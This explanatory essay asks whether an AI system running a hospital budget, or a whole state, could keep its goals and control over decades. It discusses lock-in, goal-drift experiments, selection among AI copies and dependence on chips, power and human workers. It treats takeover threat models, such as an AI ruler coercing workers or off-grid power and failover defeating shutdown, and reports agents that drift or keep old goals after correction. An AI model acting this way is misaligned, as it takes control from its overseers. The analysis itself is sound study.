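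Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned a faulty welfare model after a trial, even though it had spent about €500,000 on it. In *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe how the city developed the model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Early tests showed bias against some groups, including people without Dutch nationality, and the developers corrected for it. When the city tried the model on real applications for about three months in 2023, the model was biased against different groups, including women and Dutch nationals, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city still had its caseworkers, so it could return to its old method at once.

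## Keeping the same goals through updates and replacements

Amsterdam could drop its welfare model because its caseworkers were still there. An institution that depends on AI is more likely to replace a model than to drop it. Suppose the hospital's supplier replaces the model behind the budget system every six months. After ten years and 20 replacements, the staff may still talk about "the budget system" as if one thing had been in charge throughout.

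### What has to stay the same

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. If a controller is a particular set of weights, no AI system will control this hospital for longer than six months, because the weights will have changed by then. This definition seems too strict, since a finance director's brain changes whenever she learns something, but we still consider her the same director. It is also too loose, because it would count the copies running in forty hospitals as one controller, even if they had different instructions and competed for the same nurses.

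Goals are a better candidate for what has to last. If version five pursues the same goals as version four, control has passed on intact even if they share no weights. But by Chin and colleagues' definition, a controller must be able to drop a goal that no longer makes sense, so the goals can't all be fixed. Some deeper aim has to last and guide how they change.

If the supplier decides what each version's goals are, the supplier keeps control and the models are its tools. It would have less control if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree in which people decide which designs get copied, but not which designs the AI systems come up with. The supplier could then reject one version without being able to specify the next.

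The office of budget-setter may outlast the AI system that holds it, but the office can pass to a successor with opposite aims. So it matters most who chooses the successor, and by what standard. An AI system has kept control in a meaningful sense if one version could pick or train the next to share its aims, and nobody else could overrule the choice.

A system can lose its goals gradually even if it chooses each replacement carefully. Say the original version gives 40% of the budget to emergency care, and a new version passes if its share is within one percentage point of its predecessor's. Twenty replacements could take the share down to 20% without any version failing the test. If the tester instead compares every version with the original, the share stays between 39% and 41%.

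### Dynasties, parties and friars

Human rulers have the same problem, and they have solved different parts of it. Japan's imperial family has held the throne for well over a thousand years, but it lost control of the government to military rulers called shoguns for most of the time between 1192 and 1868.

The Chinese Communist Party has kept control since 1949 while changing its goals. Within a decade of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had dismantled the collective farms he created. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule for only four years longer if nobody aged, since dictators also lose power for other reasons.

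Religious orders have tried hard to preserve their goals. Francis of Assisi's Rule forbade his friars to accept money, and in his Testament of 1226 he told them not to add interpretations to the Rule. Four years later Pope Gregory IX ruled that the Testament was not binding and let agents handle money on the friars' behalf. The text of the Rule had not changed, but the friars disagreed about how to apply it, and the pope had the power to decide from outside the order.

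### The case for permanent lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove these weaknesses. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is.

They first argue that an institution with AGI could save an entire digital mind and consult it centuries later. A written constitution, by contrast, leaves gaps because nobody can ask its writers about cases they never imagined. If the founders wanted to preserve democracy, for example, they could spend years discussing with an AI system what counts as democracy, save the system, and have their successors restart it whenever a hard case came up.

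The saved mind has to survive damage to the hardware that stores it. Suppose it takes up 16 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would be close to random noise after a few thousand years. If the institution instead keeps 21 copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most copies have, an error becomes permanent only if at least 11 copies of the same bit flip in the same year. The chance of that happening to any of the 16 trillion bits in a million years is about one in 180 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't damage them all.

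AI systems then have to act on the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the alignment problem that developers face now, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without serious rivals could take as long as it needed. To prevent drift, the institution could frequently reset its AI workers to a tested state. Less experienced copies, which would have had fewer chances to change, could supervise more experienced ones. Freshly started copies of the original could make the most important decisions.

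Finally, the institution has to defend itself against everyone else. If it already had overwhelming military and economic power, it could produce enough loyal AI systems to watch every person individually, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt it would need to. Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of such disasters destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation is one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, and one that didn't need crops should do better.

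Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are confident about storage and defence, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to the goal. Defenders of the argument from error say that an institution with any constant yearly chance of losing control will eventually lose it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that, by the same arithmetic, a society with a constant yearly chance of entering a state it can't leave will eventually enter one.

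### Where the assumptions are weakest

The most demanding assumption is dominance. In the scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A hospital has no such backing or defences. Even if its budget system preserved the same goals faithfully, a government could close the hospital or an owner could replace the system. The argument is about how a ruler of the world might keep its position, so it explains very little about how a system that runs one organisation could do so.

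A dominant ruler does not need perfect stability from the start. It could invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. This makes lock-in easier to begin, but the ruler's methods would still be poor for a long early period.

The friars' problem is harder to remove. Suppose the hospital's founders store the goal "protect emergency care", and 30 years later home monitors catch most heart attacks before they happen. The stored goal doesn't specify whether money for the monitors counts as emergency care. A perfect copy of the original mind has no information about the monitors. Learning enough to judge them would change it slightly, and nobody could be certain whether a surprising answer came from new information or a changed goal.

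Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction guarantees correct storage and calculation but can't prevent a goal from shifting when an AI system correctly processes what it learns. They suggest that the goal has probably drifted if a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the new reasoning, is sure that the reasoning breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Another warning sign is that copies reach different answers after hearing the same arguments in different orders. A majority vote among many copies would remove random drift, but copies that share a blind spot would all drift the same way.

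If these checks failed, the institution could refuse to consider the troublesome question, or stop all philosophy and technological progress. Its goals would then stay stable because the world would stay familiar. Only a dominant institution could do this, since a hospital that tried it would lose its patients to other hospitals. Even a dominant institution would still face new diseases. By Ashby's law, a controller with a fixed set of responses can't counter a growing variety of disturbances, so a frozen civilisation would need enough responses in reserve for every new disease it might meet. Finnveden and colleagues think such stagnation could last for millions of years on Earth.

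### Agents that inherit a goal from their predecessors

Researchers have measured **goal drift**, a gradual change in what a system pursues, over much shorter periods. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to manage simulated investments for one purpose while messages pushed them towards another. Every agent tested drifted more when the task was long, required adaptation and put the agent under pressure. The agents drifted partly because they increasingly imitated patterns in their own earlier behaviour.

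Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models kept to their goals much better when working alone. They told models to maximise profit but sent them news and messages in favour of cutting emissions. Environmentally friendly stocks earned less. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted noticeably. The other models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and could see its full record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady alone, continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

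In a longer version with a planned change of goal, several models recognised the right goal but only partly pursued it. They put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the unprofitable ones they had inherited. A new finance director might similarly fail to cancel her predecessor's building projects.

When the researchers changed the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering usually switched to the new one. Failing to switch is as bad as drifting from a goal for an owner who wants to correct the system.

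The simulations were short, with ten runs per experiment, and used models from 2025 and earlier. Menon and colleagues also tested an emergency room in which models had orders to put insured patients first but were under pressure to favour the sickest, a drift many people would prefer. They found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. Still, the results complicate the plan to cure drift with resets. A fresh copy of the hospital's budget system will need its predecessor's files, which record what the hospital has promised its suppliers, and those files may pass on the drift.

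Suppliers who test a new model before installing it also face the problem that good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. Menon and colleagues also gave models two contradictory goals, one in their standing instructions and the other in a later message from a user. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the standing instructions in every run. Qwen3-235B did next best, although it had continued in the wrong direction after taking over from GPT-4o-mini in another test. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly, although it had resisted drift better than Qwen in some of the other experiments. A new budget system might likewise match the old one on every routine test but behave differently in the first epidemic.

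### The argument that selection wins in the end

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that no method could preserve an AI system's goals for long enough. Their theory is called **substrate-needs convergence**, a substrate being the material that something consists of. It treats an advanced AI system as a changing population of parts, including software and the machines that make more machines. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out their reasoning in nine steps:

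1. No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent system can't foresee.
3. As a result, some new parts will act in ways that favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preserving the goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
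6. Over time, the parts that best meet their own needs replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever its original goals were.

If the first six steps hold, an AI ruler would eventually lose control of itself, even with no human opponents left. Parts of it that happen to bring about more of themselves would become more common, even if nobody programmed a desire to grow.

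Suppose one in a million parts multiplies 1% faster each month than the rest. After about 116 years, these parts make up half the system. If the controller finds and removes 2% of them every month, they die out. But if it can't detect one in 20 of them, those keep multiplying and make up half the system after about 141 years, only 25 years later than with no removal. Ellen likewise argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that error correction leaves undetectable variants free to spread.

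He also reports Landry's estimate that selection of this kind would wipe out the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. His reasons are that AI parts could reuse existing functions, that standard hardware makes code easy to copy, and that factories can produce hardware in days or months. These are reasons to expect faster evolution than in animals, but they don't support the specific figure of 500 years.

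*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which no longer need people to maintain them. The theory therefore doesn't cover the hospital's budget system, because that system doesn't build its own servers and people can still refuse to run it.

### Objections and replies

Supporters and critics both regard the fifth step as the crux. One critic replied to Ellen that copies of an AI system could continually compare their entire software and switch off any copy that differed. Selection can't occur if no variation survives. Ellen answered that comparing software works for flipped bits but not for vaguer errors, such as a neural network's false beliefs or unexpected interactions between automated factories. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that a flawlessly copied system can still change as it learns, but they and Ellen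 disagree about whether supervision can catch what the comparison misses.

In the LessWrong discussion of the nine steps, a reader objected that small errors needn't build up, because people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A defender of the theory replied that a panel blew off a Boeing airliner in flight even after two earlier disasters had led to tighter controls. This example shows that control can fail, but not that failures must accumulate. Most airliners fly for decades without a fatal accident.

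Another reader proposed a hundred layers of defence, each able to report faults in the others, so that selection would have to defeat all of them at once. The post's author replied that a more intelligent system is also more complex, and that the burden on its controls grows faster than their capacity. The author called this claim central to the theory but said they did not understand the mathematics behind it. When someone asked for the proof of the fifth step, Ellen said readers might not recognise it as a proof without many hours of preparation. The step remains an assertion until other people can check the proof.

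Some of the evidence favours layered defences. Anders Sandberg, who has discussed the theory at length with Landry, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that redundancy might make AI far more reliable once its error rate falls below a threshold, as in von Neumann's machines. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), each safeguard used alone either failed to stop deceptive beliefs from taking over a simulated population of models or badly reduced performance. Combining better evaluators with tests that kept changing did stop them.

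Critics also argue that an AI system with good goals would see the danger and stop modifying itself, or shut itself down. Defenders reply that a system that holds itself back could lose to one that doesn't. They add that if a worldwide system began to shut down, the parts hardest to switch off would survive. The first reply doesn't apply to a ruler that has already eliminated its rivals, the case Finnveden and colleagues describe.

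Deliberate design may also be faster than selection. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares populations that adapt by natural selection, by passing on what they learn, and by searching for their own improvements. The last kind adapts fastest. Ellen replies that design is fast but narrow. Engineers invented cameras far faster than evolution produced eyes, but cameras don't heal themselves.

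### When selection protects a goal

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model suggesting that the direction of selection depends on who helps AI systems recover from failures, whereas Landry and Ellen treat selection as pushing in one direction. In the model, an aligned AI system spends some of its resources helping people, so it makes fewer copies of itself than a self-directed one. But systems that share weights and data centres can fail together. If people then restore mainly the systems that helped them, helping works like insurance, and selection can favour it.

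The protection disappears if people can't tell which systems helped them, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Landry and Ellen worry about a self-sufficient AI population, and the model offers some support for their concern in that case.

Lo and Zhao also examine what happens while people can still cut the number of copies that a system makes. Suppose helping people costs a system 10% of its copies, pretending to help costs 15%, escaping control costs 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be with no costs or penalties:

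| Cut in copies for systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The penalty favours helpful systems only if it is a cut of between about 12% and 56%. If it is weaker, self-directed systems stay ahead. If it is stronger, pretenders gain the advantage, because inspectors misjudge some honest systems and penalise them heavily. An AI ruler that policed its own copies would face the same trade-off, and could end up with subordinates that had evolved to pass its inspections.

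A period of good control also has no lasting effect by itself. If helping reduces a type's growth by 5% per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, then the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation after controls and targeted help end. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model also starts with several types. If exact copying had removed all but one and no new type could arise, selection would have no effect.

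### What each side would have to show

Finnveden and colleagues need evidence that an AI system can learn about a changing world for a very long time and still apply its goals as the original system would have. Developers could start collecting this evidence now by saving a model, having its successors run a simulated institution through 50 updates, and giving the saved model and the latest version the same difficult cases. Where the answers differed, developers could show the saved model the latest version's reasons and record whether it accepted them. A low rate of unexplained differences would support lock-in, particularly if it stayed low when researchers introduced events that nobody had planned for. Defenders of lock-in would also have to explain how any institution becomes dominant before its own methods fail.

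Landry and Ellen need a proof of the fifth step that specialists in control theory can check, or at least a simulation in which growth-oriented parts take over despite exact copying, outside inspection and a controller that looks for them. Either would also have to show how long the takeover takes. *Limits to Control*, a summary of their research field, defines "long term" as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. If selection took 300 years to defeat an AI ruler's controls, the ruler's control would outlast everyone who lived under it in the first two centuries.

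## Electricity, chips and human maintenance

A hospital's AI budget system could keep the same goals through 20 replacements, but it would still stop within a second of losing power. It runs on chips in a building that the hospital's staff have probably never seen. Even if the system made no mistakes, it would depend on many people who have never heard of the hospital to keep that building working.

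### Electricity and cooling

The supplier might run the budget system in one of the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computers at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could draw 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. About four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

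Less than half of a data center's electricity reaches the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Much of the rest goes to cooling. Liquid flows through metal plates in the servers, absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors. If the pumps stop, the servers have to shut down before they overheat.

A single hospital's budget system would need very little of this power. A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. If each of the system's 20 daily decisions took a thousand times as much, it would use 12 kilowatt-hours a day, less than half of what an average American household uses. The system could run on a few servers in the hospital's basement, beside the emergency generator, if the supplier agreed to install the model there.

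A system that directed a state would need a large supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres worldwide at about 30,000 megawatts at the end of 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, and that gas turbines and transformers became harder to buy. An operator who loses a large transformer may wait a long time for a replacement.

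### How fast the chips would fail

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 220 of them from faults in the GPUs or their memory. That is roughly 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, half the chips would be gone in about seven and a half years.

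This greatly overstates the permanent loss, because most faults don't destroy anything. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. If each failure had destroyed a chip, ByteDance would have had to replace all 9,600 about four times. Instead, its training jobs ran productively 97% of the time.

Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *HardwareDx* that technicians can fix many faults by taking a part out and plugging it back in. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes 128 second-hand GPUs that ran for a year and had 58 incidents. Restarts fixed 50 of the incidents, and the other eight required new parts, only one of which was a GPU. The operators had first tested the GPUs and sorted them by quality, so an untested batch might have done worse.

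Newer figures from Meta suggest a lower fault rate than Llama 3's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about three such faults per 100 GPUs a year. This estimate may be too low, because the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which would be nearly three times as many interruptions per server.

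Here is how long a stock of chips would last at different rates of permanent loss, if the rate stayed constant:

| Chips lost per year | Half gone after | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (every Llama 3 fault destroys a chip) | about 7½ years | 41% | 7% |
| 3% (every fault at the newer rate does) | 23 years | 74% | 41% |
| 1% (one in three at the newer rate does) | 69 years | 90% | 74% |

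Chips probably won't fail at a constant rate as they age. The longest detailed record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran for almost seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) found that survival depended heavily on cooling. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest section survived for three years. After six years, survival within that section ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on how close a chip was to the source of cold air. Even these results required engineers to rework the GPU assemblies twice and the circuit boards once.

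Much shorter estimates usually describe how long a chip is worth running rather than how long it works. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years because the technology improves so quickly, while Nvidia defends four to six, as SpaceDaily reports. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. A ruler with no competitors could keep using old chips until they broke. It might also speed them up with better software, which analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. That would make up for losing half of the chips.

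Without technicians, the servers would stop long before the chips wore out. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and a fault in one can stop the whole machine. In Meta's newer data, 78% of interruptions came from hardware. If each of those interruptions had permanently disabled a server, half the servers would have been lost in about 13 months. The electricity would probably fail sooner, because power stations need operators and fuel, and the backup generators at many data centres have only enough diesel for a day or two.

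### Where new chips come from

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Its share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reports. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that its competitors Intel and Samsung both sold 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, before TSMC did. But manufacturers of the most advanced chips generally depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

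These factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who debates him there, replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could relearn the rest by trial and error.

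An interruption in chip supply would only slowly threaten an AI system's control. If the system had twice as many chips as it needed and lost 3% of them a year, it would have about 23 years to restart production before it ran short, but much less time to find someone to repair failed pumps.

### Willing workers, paid workers or none

How much power maintenance workers have over an AI ruler depends on what the ruler needs from them. If they will work only for a ruler they approve of, they can end its control by refusing to work. If the ruler can pay or coerce them, it needs money or force but not their approval. If machines do all the maintenance, the ruler doesn't need human workers.

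An AI system would not have to be self-sufficient to rule for decades, just as no emperor had to be. Every human ruler has paid or coerced other people, because nobody can grow the food, make the weapons and guard the palace alone. Hume was right that a tyrant must persuade his guards, but the farmers who feed those guards can work for wages or out of fear.

*Silicon leash*, a blog post, argues that chipmaking is an exception because a ruler could force engineers to turn up but couldn't make them reveal why a batch of chips seems wrong to them. It concludes that an AI system would need their cooperation for at least a decade. But forced expert work has sometimes succeeded. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber as a prisoner in the late 1930s and early 1940s. Cooperation also doesn't require approval, since chip engineers in Taiwan already work for salaries without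 asking which hospitals will use the chips or who will be in charge of them.

In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry that support them, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She uses it as a forecasting milestone, and accepts that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs.

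Self-sufficiency matters more for causing human extinction than for keeping control. Michael Vermeer led a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that studied whether AI could kill everybody. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things it would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system already in control could order people to do its work and would have no reason to hurry. Neither article gives a reason why an AI ruler that kept people alive would have to do without their labour.

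Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it. The number affects how hard a takeover would be. An AI system that needed ten million workers would have to keep much of an economy running, while one that needed a thousand could bribe or threaten them individually.

These workers might not need much expertise. Lee thinks an AI system could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras. He doubts that people would put up with it. In *The industrial explosion*, Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion. It suggests that AI might make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while the number of people doing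 manual work doubles. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, though Forethought is unsure of all three figures.

### When robots could take over the work

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both expect AI to become much more capable, so they disagree mainly about the physical world.

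Cotra believes that poor control software limits robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robot designs useful, and companies would race to automate chipmaking because they can't get enough chips. She also thinks superintelligent systems might instead invent small biological machines that copy themselves, which would make humanoid robots unnecessary.

Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Once a robot can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to build a large supply of cheap, repairable ones. Meanwhile, most employers will prefer a simple machine that does 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to do the rest. That remaining work keeps people necessary everywhere. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its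 robots can't clear one kind of blockage, somebody has to be there to clear it.

Economic models predict shorter timelines because they assume that machines can already do the hardest jobs. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US records of what each industry buys from every other, and estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. At that speed, robots that did 1% of the supply chain's work could do all of it in less than seven years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. But an economy can grow that quickly only after machines can do every essential job, including Lee's last 1%.

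RAND's study gives no date for self-sufficiency. These forecasts also do not show how long an AI system would need paid workers, because it could keep paying them for as long as it had the money.

### The state of robotics

Humanoid robots are now selling in the tens of thousands, but estimates differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts worldwide shipments at over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, while an industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) puts them at more than 40,000 in China alone. In early December, HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* estimated over 38,000 for the first nine months. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids were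 still in laboratories and showrooms as of October.

Robot production could grow quickly if they became useful. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that the tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which would currently allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assumed people would still run the expansion.

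The number of robots at work depends as much on how long they last as on how many are made each year. If factories make 3 million a year and each lasts one year, there will never be more than 3 million at work. If each lasts ten years, there will eventually be 30 million, which might be enough to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess. Lee therefore wants to watch repair costs as well as sales.

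Robots can work more easily in data centres than in mines, because the floors are flat and the equipment is standard. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). People still supervise the delicate work. One of Meta's inventory robots can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, tbreak reports, so people have to do some of the checks. Microsoft wants robots to handle everything from installing server racks to repairing and removing them.

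At Google, AI does much of the diagnosis of faulty hardware, but technicians still make the repairs. Wen and colleagues describe a system that identifies faulty parts and tells a technician what to do. It reduced the time machines spent out of service by 18.3% for GPUs and 16.1% for Google's own chips. Expert technicians take over after too many failed attempts. This resembles Lee's earpieces, except that Google's managers set the technicians' goals.

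### Whether people could cut the power

As long as people supply an AI system's electricity, they can in principle stop it by cutting the power. A hospital that wanted to stop its AI budget system would first try something simpler, such as cancelling the system's account or blocking its connection to the payment software. Cutting the power would be a last resort if the system had taken over those controls.

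A growing number of data centres may not depend on the public grid. The International Energy Agency reports that developers who face long waits for grid connections are planning their own gas-fired power plants, mostly in the United States, though many of these projects are at an early stage. According to Ostrovsky, Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days with gas turbines. A grid operator can't switch off a site that generates its own electricity, so somebody would have to cut off the gas supply or enter the site to shut it down.

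The model may also be running elsewhere. Cloud software routinely moves work to another data centre when one fails, so people might have to shut down sites in several countries at the same time. Even after a successful shutdown, the model would remain intact in storage and could be restarted years later, whereas patients who depend on the same data centre could die within hours.

A large data centre can run work for many customers at once, so switching it off to stop an AI system would also stop unrelated services. If hospitals, banks and grid operators all use it, the shutdown could do more harm than the AI system was doing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services that come to rely on it, and calls for emergency plans.

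Suppose a government wants to remove an AI system whose bad decisions cost the country £200 million a year. Each day without the data centre costs £50 million until people can restore the services by other means:

| Time to restore services | Cost of switching off | Years of bad decisions that cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | £100 million | 6 months |
| 10 days | £500 million | 2½ years |
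| 60 days | £3 billion | 15 years |

An off switch is a real check on an AI system only if people can manage without what it turns off. If recovery from a shutdown took two days, a government would have good reason to switch the system off, but if it took 60 days, a minister who expected to be in office for three years would probably leave it running.

After a large blackout, engineers have to restart power stations in a careful order, matching supply to demand at each step. If they rely on AI to plan the restart, and have just switched off the data centre it runs in, they may struggle to restore electricity to anybody. An AI ruler would depend on the grid too, so it couldn't black out a country to punish resistance without endangering its own power supply.

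People can cope without electricity for a short time. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, hospitals used generators, shops took cash, and most homes had electricity again by the next morning. But the engineers still knew how to restore it, and nobody had to keep anything switched off for months.

Practising shutdowns regularly would make the threat of one more believable. Ostrovsky describes a proposal for American data centres to cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown, by shutting down partially at times of peak demand. This would free 76,000 megawatts on the grid. The proposal is meant to save grid capacity, but during some of these shutdowns hospitals could try to pay staff, order supplies and set budgets without AI, and find out which of these jobs they could no longer do.
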